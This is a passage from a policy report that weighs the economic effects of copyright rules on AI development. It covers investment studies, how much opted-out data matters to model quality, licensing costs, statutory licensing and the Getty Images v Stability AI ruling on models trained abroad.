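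In an earlier version of *Lost in the Clouds*, Borek, Christensen and colleagues estimated that these rulings cost cloud companies $4.6 million a quarter in France and $2.8 million a quarter in Germany, a total of $87 million over eight quarters in France and 18 in Germany. But their main model, which uses shares of IT investment, gives only about $16 million for France in 2009 and 2010 and $3 million for Germany up to the end of 2008. Lerner and Rafert's 2015 version omits the $87 million figure.

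Recorded venture capital investment in cloud companies rose in both France and Germany. French companies received none in the three years before the Wizzgo ruling and $3.6 million in the two years after it. German companies received none from 2004 to 2008, then $5.5 million by the end of 2010. The "loss" arises because investment rose faster in the rest of the EU. It assumes that without the rulings France and Germany would have kept pace with their neighbours, although neither had attracted any such investment before. The rulings closed some services, but we can't tell from these data how much investment they prevented.

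### Singapore's move to fair use

In January 2005, long before it added an exception for data analysis, Singapore replaced its narrow "fair dealing" rule with one much closer to American fair use. *A Counterfactual Impact Analysis of Fair Use Policy on Copyright Related Industries* (Ghafele and Gibert, 2014) looked for effects in two groups of industries. The first made or sold equipment that people can use for private copying, such as computers, disk drives and recorders. The second, which included publishing and film, depended on copyright. A control group included makers of circuit boards and cameras.

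For each group, Ghafele and Gibert drew a straight line through its share of the economy in 1999–2004 and extended it to 2010. On that trend, the copying industries would have made up 1.68% of GDP in 2010, but they made up 5.02%. The control group's share was 0.44%, almost exactly on its trend. Subtracting the control group's tiny deviation left a gain of 3.33% of GDP for the copying industries. The copyright industries made up 0.55% of GDP, below the predicted 0.78%.

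The 3.33% figure depends on a poor forecast. The copying industries' output fell by about a fifth between 1999 and 2003, a period that included the dot-com collapse, and the straight-line forecast assumes it would have kept falling until 2010. But output had already risen by 10% in 2004, the year before the law changed.

The control group can't correct for this. In Ghafele and Gibert's figures, its output grew by about 4% a year before 2005 while the copying industries' output shrank by 2%, so there was little reason to expect the two to move together afterwards. The control group was also less than a tenth the size of the copying industries. Even if it had doubled its predicted share of GDP, the estimated gain would have fallen by only 0.43 percentage points, to about 2.9.

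Singapore's 2005 reform also covered more than fair use. Under a trade agreement with the United States, the country extended copyright from 50 to 70 years after the author's death, introduced fixed-range damages for infringement, and updated its patent and trademark laws. A standard regression on the 23 separate industries, instead of the three totals, shows no statistically significant effect on either the copying or the copyright industries.

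Ghafele and Gibert caution that their method can show only a correlation. Their article received no funding, but it draws on a 2010 report that Google paid for. Even if the result were sound, it would mostly be about equipment sales, as in Palmedo's study of hardware companies, and we could learn little from it about training data.

### The EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, to process personal data, and to collect only what they need for a stated purpose. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher. The GDPR is a closer parallel to limits on AI training data than rules on television recorders are, because it restricts what data a company may collect and reuse.

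Several studies found that the GDPR had negative economic effects. *The effect of the GDPR on AI innovation*, a master's thesis from Nijmegen (Desmet, 2025), reports that Jia and co-authors found a fall in EU venture investment relative to the United States. Frey and Presidente found lower sales and especially profits among companies exposed to the law, particularly small ones. Janssen and co-authors found that about a third of available apps left the EU market. But Godinho de Matos and Adjerid found no such burden on well-established European firms.

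Investment can fall relative to the United States even when total investment does not. If an investor moves $10 million from a start-up in Berlin to one in Boston, the gap between Europe and America widens by $20 million, although Europe has lost only $10 million and total investment is unchanged. Whether total investment fell matters less to a government that cares only about its own country, but the change in the gap still overstates that country's loss.

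A company that moves abroad must still follow the GDPR if it handles the data of people in the EU. In this respect the law resembles a market-access rule, and companies can avoid it only by staying out of Europe, as the departing apps did. Some AI developers have since delayed releases there.

Desmet studied AI directly, using data from 2014 to 2020 on patents, publications and venture investment. One method was synthetic control, which compares the affected country with a weighted mix of unaffected countries that matches its past. Norland, for example, might be compared with a mix of 60% Sorland and 40% another neighbour. Most outcomes were lower than expected after the GDPR, but not by a statistically significant amount.

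This result is consistent with either no effect or a moderate one. The law took effect across the EU on the same day, so the 27 countries aren't 27 independent tests. The effects became more negative and statistically significant when Desmet took countries' technological capabilities and governance into account. That may reflect a real difference between countries, but researchers who examine many outcomes and groups of countries will find some significant results by chance. The data also end less than three years after the law took effect and before the boom in generative AI, so they can't show whether any damage lasted or how the law affects today's developers.

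### From television recorders to AI models

The Cablevision case is the best evidence here that a copyright ruling can affect investment, mainly because of the comparison between American states. It probably applies most directly to AI start-ups whose investors fear a lawsuit. Such fears are reasonable, since Ross Intelligence closed because of the cost of its case. A clear American ruling on fair use could therefore increase investment in these companies, but the Cablevision data are too limited to predict by how much.

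An AI developer can train a model abroad and still offer it at home, so a ban on unlicensed training might drive training out of the country without stopping the product. Cablevision, by contrast, had to serve American customers under American law, so an unfavourable ruling would have stopped its service.

The effect also depends on how hard it is to get a licence. Lerner and Rafert conclude that strong copyright combined with high negotiating costs deters investment. Barker (2013), in *Agreed Use and Fair Use*, argues that the internet reduces those costs, so countries should have fewer copyright exceptions. Both arguments apply to AI, because a developer can sign one contract with Reddit but can't negotiate with the owner of every blog. A ban on unlicensed training would probably do less harm to a company that needs a few large archives than to one that needs the whole web.

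None of these studies measured how good the resulting products were. A start-up with an extra $10 million may spend it on salespeople, and the model of a start-up that loses access to some data may work almost as well without it. Lerner and Rafert also left out what large companies spend from their own budgets, which is how Google and Meta pay for their models. So even with a reliable estimate of lost venture capital, we could not work out how many months a country had fallen behind the frontier.

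## How much worse is a model trained without restricted data?

Small models trained without pages from websites that block AI crawlers do about as well on tests of general knowledge as models trained with them. There may be a gap in medicine, and researchers have found a clearer one for Norwegian. The models in these experiments are far smaller than frontier models, so we can only estimate how much worse a frontier model would be.

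How much worse the model is also depends on how much data a rule excludes. A British developer without licences usually loses far more data than a European one that only has to respect opt-outs.

### How much text is off limits

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins of training data, measured the first wave of opt-outs across 14,000 web domains behind three popular training datasets (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024, *Consent in Crisis*). In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens came from sites whose robots.txt file fully barred at least one major AI or archive crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5–7% overall and 20–33% among the largest sources. For large news sites it was nearly 45%, up from 3% a year earlier.

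Newer surveys count websites instead of tokens. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) covers 11,100 sites, and Thunderbit checked the 10,000 most visited sites in May 2026. Both companies sell tools for scraping websites. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues read the files of 569 start-ups in October 2026.

| Type of site | Share blocking an AI crawler | Source |
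|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 64% | Zyte |
| Publishing | 49% | Zyte |
| News sites among the 10,000 most visited | 47% | Thunderbit |
| Academic sites among the 10,000 most visited | 15% | Thunderbit |
| Government sites among the 10,000 most visited | 5% | Thunderbit |
| Software and finance start-ups | 3% (training crawlers only) | Mehri and colleagues |
| Accounting and auditing | 1% | Zyte |

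Estimates of how many news publishers block AI crawlers vary with the sample. About half of some 500 publishers block at least one, according to *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. Press Gazette reports that about 80% of the 100 top news sites in Britain and America block training crawlers. Publishers may also block more where the law gives them a reason to. Thunderbit found blocks on 22 of 25 German news sites and 12 of 15 French ones, though these samples are tiny.

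*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. A developer who obeys robots.txt, the file where sites list these restrictions, therefore loses a larger share of reputable news than of misinformation.

Opt-outs will probably keep spreading. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for more than 20% of web domains, announced in July 2026 that it would start blocking training crawlers by default in September. The block would apply to pages with adverts on domains new to its service (Lee and Becker, *Your site, your rules*). Cloudflare has since let sites refuse training without disappearing from Google's search results (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*). Before that, fear of losing search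 traffic was a good reason not to opt out.

The largest uncertainty is about terms of use. Longpre and colleagues found that 45–55% of tokens came from sites whose terms restricted the use of their data in some way. Most crawlers ignore such terms. If courts accepted them as valid opt-outs, the share of text off limits in the EU could rise from less than a tenth to about half.

### General knowledge

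Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained two models that differed only in their data. Each had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 100 billion tokens. The first model's tokens came from the full FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. The second model's tokens came from the same collection after the researchers removed every page from sites that blocked any of the main AI crawlers in January 2025, which shrank the collection by 8%.

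Across ten standard tests, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5%, and the model trained without opted-out data averaged 42.8%. The second model's lead comes from a single test, Winogrande, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to. Without Winogrande, the model trained on all the data leads by 41.4% to 41.1%. Both differences are too small to mean much.

Some of these tests could hardly have revealed a difference, because removing the best pages about a subject can't make a model much worse at it if the model has learned almost nothing about it. Both models scored 32% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions where guessing gives 25%. On a five-option test of common sense they scored 20–21%, which is no better than guessing.

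Fan and colleagues also didn't test what happens when restrictions leave a developer short of text. Both models were trained on 100 billion tokens, because even the reduced collection contained far more than that. The experiment therefore measured whether opt-outs make the mixture of text worse.

The model that respected opt-outs did worse on some more specialised questions, which tested it on facts taken from tables and lists and on false claims that people had written to fool a model.

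### News and medicine

Fan and colleagues also tested what would happen if the whole news industry opted out. Taking out 1,158 news publishers removed another 4% of the tokens. The average score hardly changed, and neither did scores on questions about political claims and facts that change over time.

One reason is that other websites republish the news. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive words or word pieces with a *New York Times* article. After the researchers removed sites that had opted out, 0.267% still did, so three-quarters of the overlap remained. A rule that also kept out unauthorised reposts would exclude more data than this experiment did.

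The models trained without restricted data did seem to lose some details found in particular articles. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about *New York Times* stories, the model trained on everything scored 28.9% and the one trained without opted-out data scored 27.5%. Guessing would score 25%, so the 1.4-point gap is more than a third of the first model's margin over guessing, but with only 1,000 questions it could easily be due to chance.

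For medicine, Fan and colleagues started with a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens. They trained it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from medical sites that block crawlers, such as WebMD and the journals of the American Medical Association. Adding those pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%.

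In a shorter version of the experiment, the first score fell by 0.4 points and the second rose by 0.6. The medical pages also raised the score on an unrelated test about changing facts by 1.3 points, which roughly indicates how much these results vary by chance. A medical gap is still plausible, because the most important medical sites with opt-outs held about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion for the corresponding news sites.

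### Books and small languages

A developer who can't use an English web page can usually find another on the same subject, but there are fewer alternatives in Norwegian. After Norwegian rights holders demanded payment for AI training, the culture ministry asked the National Library to measure how much their works contribute. To measure this, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each for *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*.

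The basic dataset contained 40 billion words of web pages, public documents, computer code and works out of copyright. The extended one had 82 billion words, including protected books and newspapers. The researchers trained one model from scratch on each dataset for the same number of steps, so training went through the basic dataset about three times and the extended one about twice. The model trained on the extended dataset scored 6.7% higher on average across 28 tasks.

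Protected works may not account for all of this gain. Books and newspapers made up only about 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words. The rest included more text in other languages, which the researchers added to keep the proportions the same.

They then trained the basic model further on one kind of protected work at a time. Newspapers raised its average score by 6.4% and nonfiction books by 3.2%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4%. These models received 16% more training than the basic model, and no comparison model received the same extra training on unrestricted text. The gains may therefore be overstated, but the ranking of the three kinds of work is more reliable. The tests also covered skills such as translation, summarising and answering factual questions, but not story writing, though fiction made the model's writing more varied.

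When de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, adding the protected works made very little difference. Mistral may already have learned enough from other data, or it may have been trained on similar protected works. Its developer has not disclosed the training data. If Mistral was trained on such works, a model built on it would still depend on them, even though another company did the copying.

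Commercial models learn the contents of particular books. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google passages from 12,916 books with a character's name removed. The models filled in the name more accurately if the book was in the pirate collection Books3. The effect was larger for less popular books, perhaps because reviews, summaries and quotations of famous ones are common on the web. A ban on unlicensed books would therefore mostly reduce a model's knowledge of less popular books, though the experiment didn't measure how much those books improve its other abilities.

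### Models built only on permitted text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, gathered 8 terabytes of text that is out of copyright or that anyone may use for any purpose, including research papers, patents, court decisions, computer code and old books. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, on one and two trillion tokens. The Comma models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with a similar amount of computation.

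This comes closest to the position of a British developer who can't afford licences. But Meta released those Llama models in 2023, and the Comma team could draw on two more years of research on how to select and mix data. Better methods may have made up for worse data, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

The supply of such text is also limited. At roughly four bytes per token, the Common Pile contains about two trillion tokens, whereas leading models are trained on tens of trillions. That is enough to train a model that matches a small one from 2023, but a frontier model would need much more. Developers could license some of the additional text, or use sources that the Common Pile team excluded out of caution, such as text written by other AI models.

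Developers who only have to respect opt-outs have far more text. Apertus, a model from Swiss public universities, has up to 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If a site had opted out by blocking AI crawlers, the developers also removed its pages from earlier crawls, going back to 2013 (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). They did not train a matching model with the excluded pages, so we can't tell how much better those pages would have made it. Apertus does show that the opt-outs in place in 2025 left enough text to train a large model.

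The successor model also handles images, and its developers' treatment of sites with no opt-out information affected the amount of usable data more than the opt-outs themselves. In MINT-1T, a dataset of web pages with pictures, excluding sites known to have opted out removed about 2% of the data. Keeping only sites in the team's database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). A law that required developers to check every source could therefore exclude far more data than one that let them assume permission when they found no objection.

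### What lost text costs in computing power

A developer with less text can compensate by training a larger model. To estimate how much larger, we can use a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, in the paper that introduced their model Chinchilla:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The formula was fitted to the models of its time. Newer models use different data and methods, so it can give only a rough idea of how much worse a model trained without restricted data would be today.

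Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Suppose a legal rule took away a fifth of those tokens:

1. With all the tokens, the loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.937.
2. With 1.12 trillion tokens, the last term rises to 0.174, so the loss goes up by about 0.01. The model then gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average.
3. To get back to the original loss, the middle term has to fall to 0.073, which takes about 104 billion parameters, half as many again.
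4. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. It therefore changes by a factor of 1.49 × 0.8 = 1.19, an increase of 19%.

We can convert this into a delay if we know how fast developers' computing power grows. A reasonable stand-in is Stanford HAI's figure for the growth of the world's AI computing capacity, which is 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a developer gains an extra 19% in about eight weeks. If the computing power used for training grew fivefold a year, it would take less than six weeks.

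| Tokens lost | Rise in loss | Parameters needed | Extra computation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.004 | 1.15 times as many | 6% | 2 weeks |
| 20% | 0.011 | 1.5 times as many | 19% | 8 weeks |
| 50% | 0.035 | 4.9 times as many | 146% | 9 months |

The first row matches the opt-outs of January 2025, and the last is close to the loss if every restrictive term of use counted as an opt-out. The cost of making up for lost text rises much faster than the amount lost. Under this formula, no model, however large, could make up for a loss of more than about 77%. A larger model also costs the developer more each time someone uses it.

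The formula treats all tokens as equally useful, so these delays are too short if the lost tokens were better than average. If each lost token were worth three ordinary ones, losing 8% of the tokens would be like losing 21%, and the delay would rise from two weeks to about eight. Fan and colleagues found no sign of such a difference in general knowledge, though their models may have been too small to reveal one.

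The estimated delays could also be too long, because the formula assumes that the developer never repeats text. The Norwegian models were trained on their data two or three times, and earlier research suggested that repetition keeps helping well beyond that. A developer who has lost a fifth of the tokens could replace them by repeating a quarter of the rest.

Repeating old text in training can't teach a model about new events, such as who won yesterday's election. A chatbot can look these up if the publisher allows it. Publishers are more willing to allow this than training. IPTC found that 38% of them block OpenAI's training crawler, but only 20% block its search crawler. Reading the source also improves accuracy. In a check by Fan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7% of the *New York Times* questions correctly from memory and 99.0% when it was given the article.

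Developers can also train on synthetic text, written by other models, or on what their own users type. Synthetic text works best where a program can check it, as with code and mathematics, and is less useful for learning facts that nobody has supplied. Companies with many customers have more user data, so a start-up would find it harder to replace lost text. Even a little specialised data can help. When de la Rosa and colleagues trained their Norwegian models further on fewer than 5,000 instructions with example answers, the performance gap between models trained with and without protected works seemed to shrink.

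### From small models to frontier ones

Experiments on small models may underestimate how much a frontier model would lose, because larger models retain more of their training data. On the *New York Times* questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 24.4% with half a billion parameters, about the same as guessing, and 36.4% with 7 billion. A frontier model may therefore gain much more from a rare medical article or an obscure book than the models in these experiments could.

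Longer training might narrow the gap. When Fan and colleagues increased training from 100 billion to 1.7 trillion tokens, the gaps on their main set of factual questions shrank. More training text gives the same fact more chances to appear in an unrestricted source.

Frontier developers are also more likely to run short of text. Losing 8% of a huge collection still leaves plenty for an experiment that needs 100 billion tokens, but not for a developer who wants to use every good page on the web. The Chinchilla formula suggests that lost text is harder to replace at frontier scale, because a model that is already very large gains less from more parameters. By that formula, a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 28% more computation to make up for losing a fifth of its text, a delay of about 11 weeks. This estimate applies the formula to a model far larger than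 those used to derive it, and no developer appears to have published a matched pair of frontier models that could test it.

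## What does lawful data cost, and who can afford it?

Developers can keep using restricted text by paying for it. For the largest AI companies, the licences signed so far cost very little compared with computing power, although no one has yet paid for everything in a large training set. Small developers often have more trouble with lawyers' fees and finding out whom to pay.

### Data as a share of the bill

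According to the UK government, the global market for AI training datasets had revenue of £2.2 billion in 2024, about 1% of the £197 billion invested in AI worldwide that year. We can't infer the cost of full licensing from this comparison, because developers took most of their data without paying. The government expects that licensing every protected work in a training set could raise prices for users.

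The size of the current market is uncertain. Quartz (2026) cites one estimate of $3.59 billion for all AI training datasets in 2025 and another of $4.8 billion for dataset licensing alone, even though licensing is only part of that market.

Older estimates of what models cost do not list data as a cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) divides the development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, into hardware (47–64%), research staff (29–49%) and energy (2–6%). As Peukert points out, data affected these estimates only through the computing power needed to process it.

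Epoch AI has newer figures for Anthropic, based on press reports, and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, based on their stock market filings.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Computing for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
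| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

If payments for data fall under "other", they made up at most 27% of MiniMax's spending and 15% of Z.ai's, and probably far less, since that category also includes marketing.

Computing bills have grown a great deal since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for the year, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

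### What publishers and authors receive

Most licences are confidential, and the prices reported in the press are often estimates. The prices below come from Quartz, the UK government and Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026).

| Year | Buyer | Seller | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Microsoft | HarperCollins | $2,500 to the author of each book |
| 2025 | Amazon | *The New York Times* | $20–25 million a year |
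| 2026 | Meta | News Corp | Up to $50 million a year |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Publisher of *The Times of India* | About $5 million a year |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Indian Express Group | About $3 million a year |

Microsoft may pay more than $2,500 per book in total, because the publisher presumably takes a share on top of the author's $2,500. The only other per-book figure is the roughly $3,000 in Anthropic's piracy settlement, which was not a licence.

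The annual fees also pay for more than training. Amazon may train its models on New York Times articles, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon to Pay NYT Up to $25 Million for AI Licensing*. OpenAI uses articles from the news company Axios to answer ChatGPT users' questions, under a three-year contract signed in January 2025, Digiday reports. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, finds that training is becoming a smaller part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The price of training data alone is therefore probably lower than the fees in the table.

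Even companies that long avoided paying for data now sign licensing deals. Anthropic had relied on fair use while its rivals bought licences, but in November 2026 it paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, for the first time, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). Later that month, Meta signed a multi-year deal with the magazine publisher Condé Nast, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026).

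### Two sums

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is the largest known bill for training data. The company raised roughly $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press, so the settlement came to less than 2% of the proceeds. It also equals about two weeks of Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter of 2026. At its 2025 rate, MiniMax's total spending would take about three and a half years to reach $1.5 billion.

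The second sum is hypothetical. Suppose a developer had to pay for every book and news archive in its training set, at prices like those in the table:

1. One million books at $2,500 each cost $2.5 billion, paid once.
2. The 20 largest news groups, at $50 million each, cost $1 billion a year.
3. Another 480 news publishers, at $3 million each, cost $1.4 billion a year.

The first year costs $4.9 billion, about a tenth of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 and about 12 times MiniMax's annual spending. If OpenAI took the money from that budget, which is tripling each year, it would fall about five weeks behind schedule. The estimate depends most on the number of books. With seven million, the number of pirated copies that Anthropic downloaded, the first-year cost rises to $20 billion and the delay to five or six months. Small publishers might also accept far less than $3 million, while a publisher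 that knew the developer needed every archive could ask for more.

Books and news are only part of a training set. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of paying people to write all of its text from scratch. They assumed a writing speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries, so a 70,000-word novel would cost $150. Even at that rate, the datasets would have cost more than 10% of annual revenue at eight of the ten companies they examined, and more than all of it at three.

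On those terms, ten trillion words would cost about $21 billion, or about $360 billion at $2,500 per novel. Neither figure is a realistic forecast of licence fees, because an owner can sell the same text to many developers, and developers would not buy most of the text at such prices.

How much developers would pay for text depends on what it would cost them to do without it. By the Chinchilla formula, a trillion-parameter model that lost a fifth of its 20 trillion training tokens would need 28% more computation to perform as well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training runs of its released models in 2024. For a run at that price, the extra computation would cost $140 million, or about $3 for each novel's worth of missing text. Some books are worth much more because they contain facts that developers can't get elsewhere, and the larger model needed to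 make up for the lost text would also cost more to run. Still, $3 is so far below $2,500 that developers who had to pay book prices for all their text would probably license selected works and drop the rest.

### Lawyers, clearance and small developers

A small company can reduce its licence bill by using less data, but it can't reduce the cost of defending a lawsuit this way. A case that cost $5 million to defend would equal 0.05% of what Anthropic spent in 2025, but half the budget of a start-up with $10 million.

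Ross Intelligence began as three University of Toronto students' idea for a competition, Brinsa recounts. It closed in 2021 because of the cost of Thomson Reuters' lawsuit. Ross later lost the case, so the courts would not have allowed its product even if the company had survived. Basing its training questions on free court opinions instead would have cost an extra $500,000, if each of the 25,000 memos had taken another half-hour at $40 an hour.

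Universities and open projects often have no such substitute. A library that wants to license old books must first find the copyright owners, and the owners of about 13% of the EU's in-copyright books can't be found. According to research Peukert cites, this search can cost 20 to 50 times as much as scanning. If scanning a book costs $30, the search could cost $600 to $1,500, before any licence fee. Copyright exceptions for research reduce this problem, but they don't necessarily prevent lawsuits. The non-profit LAION had to defend itself in two German courts over a single photograph.

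Surveys of developers have found delays but have not established that copyright caused them. ACT, a trade body for small technology companies, found that nearly 60% of developers in the EU and UK had experienced launch delays, and more than a third had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation. The UK government, which cites the survey, notes that it is unclear how much of this is due to copyright. In another survey, commissioned by the technology association CCIA, 83% of 500 people working in British AI expected that a duty to disclose training data would delay products. No such duty existed yet, so these answers were predictions, and most of CCIA's members want a copyright exception.

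### Newcomers and leaders

Licensing probably slows newcomers more than leaders, and cost is not the only reason. Sellers prefer large buyers, which in turn prefer large sellers. OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the biggest publisher, according to Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options*. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts 24 deals announced by OpenAI by mid-2026, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta.

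Most newcomers would not train a frontier model even if data were free, because they can't afford the computing power. Many adapt an existing model instead and need to license only the data they add. Fees matter most to companies between these newcomers and the largest developers. MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing in nine months, so a single contract at News Corp's price would equal about a quarter of its annual spending on research computing.

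The cost of lawful data matters more in countries with few large AI developers. The United States has several leading developers that can pay it, so a rule that held back its start-ups might not affect its position in AI for years. In Britain, 70% of AI companies are micro businesses, and no frontier model is known to be trained there. Britain has few large domestic firms to make up for the loss if strict rules discourage small ones.

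Intermediaries may reduce this disadvantage. Cloudflare is introducing a system that lets publishers charge crawlers a flat rate for access, so a start-up could buy pages without negotiating a contract. Towse adds in *Cost Benefit Analysis, copyright law and AI* that many creators already license their work through collecting societies, which grant permission and collect fees for large numbers of authors.

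### A price set by law

A statutory licence would let developers use any work without asking permission or negotiating a price. They would pay a rate set by law or by a public authority. Peukert recommends this approach to the European Parliament.

Peukert's argument is that paying for existing works can't produce more of them, but creators who expect no payment may make fewer new ones. After the photo site Unsplash released images for commercial AI training, for example, uploads fell by about 20%. AI models then become less useful as their data goes out of date. In simplified form, Peukert's model is:

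value of AI = coverage × existing works × freshness^m

Coverage measures how well the works developers are allowed to use represent all works. Freshness is the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace outdated ones, capped at 1, and m is how much freshness matters. If creators make 80% of the works needed and m is 0.5, AI loses about 11% of its value.

An exception gives full coverage but doesn't pay for new works, while an opt-out also reduces coverage. Negotiated licences pay creators, but developers can't reach everyone. A statutory licence gives full coverage and pays for new works, and the best rate is the lowest one that keeps freshness at 1. Peukert's simulation gives these annual results:

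| | Statutory licence | Negotiated licences |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users | $96.7 billion | $54.9 billion |
| Profit of AI companies | $2.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Creators' gain after their costs | $0.003 billion | $32.2 billion |
| Administration | $0.2 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Total benefit | $98.8 billion | $84.6 billion |

The total is $79.8 billion for an exception without an opt-out and $73.9 billion with one. Peukert calls these numbers stylised illustrations, not policy advice. They depend on how quickly data loses its value, which nobody has measured well. If royalties are expensive to administer, the best royalty may be close to zero.

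AI companies object because free use gives them higher profits in the short run. The royalty in the simulation is also large. Creators receive $2.2 billion and AI companies keep $2.3 billion, which implies a rate of about half of sales. For Anthropic in 2025, half of sales would have been about $2.25 billion, more than half of its spending on research computing. The rate could fall as the industry grows, since 2.2% of $100 billion in sales would also raise $2.2 billion. A royalty on sales is also easier on start-ups than an upfront fee, because they owe nothing until they have sales.

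In December 2025 a committee under India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a similar system, with a mandatory licence for training on lawfully accessed works. Rights holders could not refuse, and a central body would collect royalties from developers once they made money from their models. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and preferred a copyright exception that would let rights holders opt out.

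Many rights holders object to losing the power to refuse. Britain's Council of Music Makers wants consent to be "explicit, specific and meaningful". Rights holders also have a financial reason to object, since creators in the simulation gain $32.2 billion from negotiated licences and almost nothing from a statutory one. A publisher as large as News Corp may also expect to negotiate a better price than a public authority would set.

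Publishers are trying voluntary collective licensing. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to take a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for content used in AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). A voluntary collective can save developers from negotiating with each member, but it can't license the works of anyone who doesn't join.

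## Do developers train elsewhere or withhold their models?

A developer can avoid a strict copyright rule by training its models abroad, and British law currently lets it sell those models in Britain. Some companies have also kept AI products out of Europe, usually for months, but they have mostly blamed privacy and competition law.

### How to train abroad

Because copyright is territorial, a British developer without licences has to make sure that all the copying happens in a country that allows it. It can do this in four steps:

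1. It rents computers in that country. Its staff can stay in Britain, write the code there and start the training over the internet.
2. It runs its crawler on the rented computers and stores the dataset there. Engineers must not download samples to their own laptops, because those copies would be in Britain.
3. It trains the model there, so the temporary copies in the processors' memory are abroad too.
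4. It offers the finished model in Britain, either as a download or as an online service that runs on foreign servers.

This works only for copying done abroad. A British customer who later fine-tunes the model on protected articles in Britain needs a licence.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

The leading British case on models trained abroad is the High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Stability AI is an English company, but researchers at German universities did much of the work behind its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The training data came from LAION in Hamburg, and the model was trained on an Amazon cluster outside the UK.

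Getty sued in January 2023, alleging that Stability had copied millions of its pictures. Stability accepted that at least some of them were used in training. But Getty found no evidence of any training in Britain, and it dropped the copying claim shortly before closing arguments.

Getty then relied on the rules about imports. British law forbids companies to import or distribute an "infringing copy" if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because training it in Britain would have required copying Getty's pictures there.

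The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, so the import rules can apply to software. But she ruled that an article is an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy at some point. In an earlier case, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy only while it contained the copied material. Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained Getty's pictures, so importing the weights was lawful. Getty's barrister warned that companies could then do their copying abroad and bring the resulting models into Britain. The judge replied that Parliament cannot have intended the import rules to cover a model that is not a copy.

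This reasoning depends partly on how Getty argued its case. The expert witnesses agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical versions of some training images, but Getty did not claim that the weights contained any of its own images. A photographer who could prove that a model had memorised one of their pictures might have a better chance.

In December 2025 Smith let Getty appeal because the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", Tobitt (2025) reports. She refused Stability permission to challenge her limited trade mark findings against it, according to Popple and Acton (2026). Getty's case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

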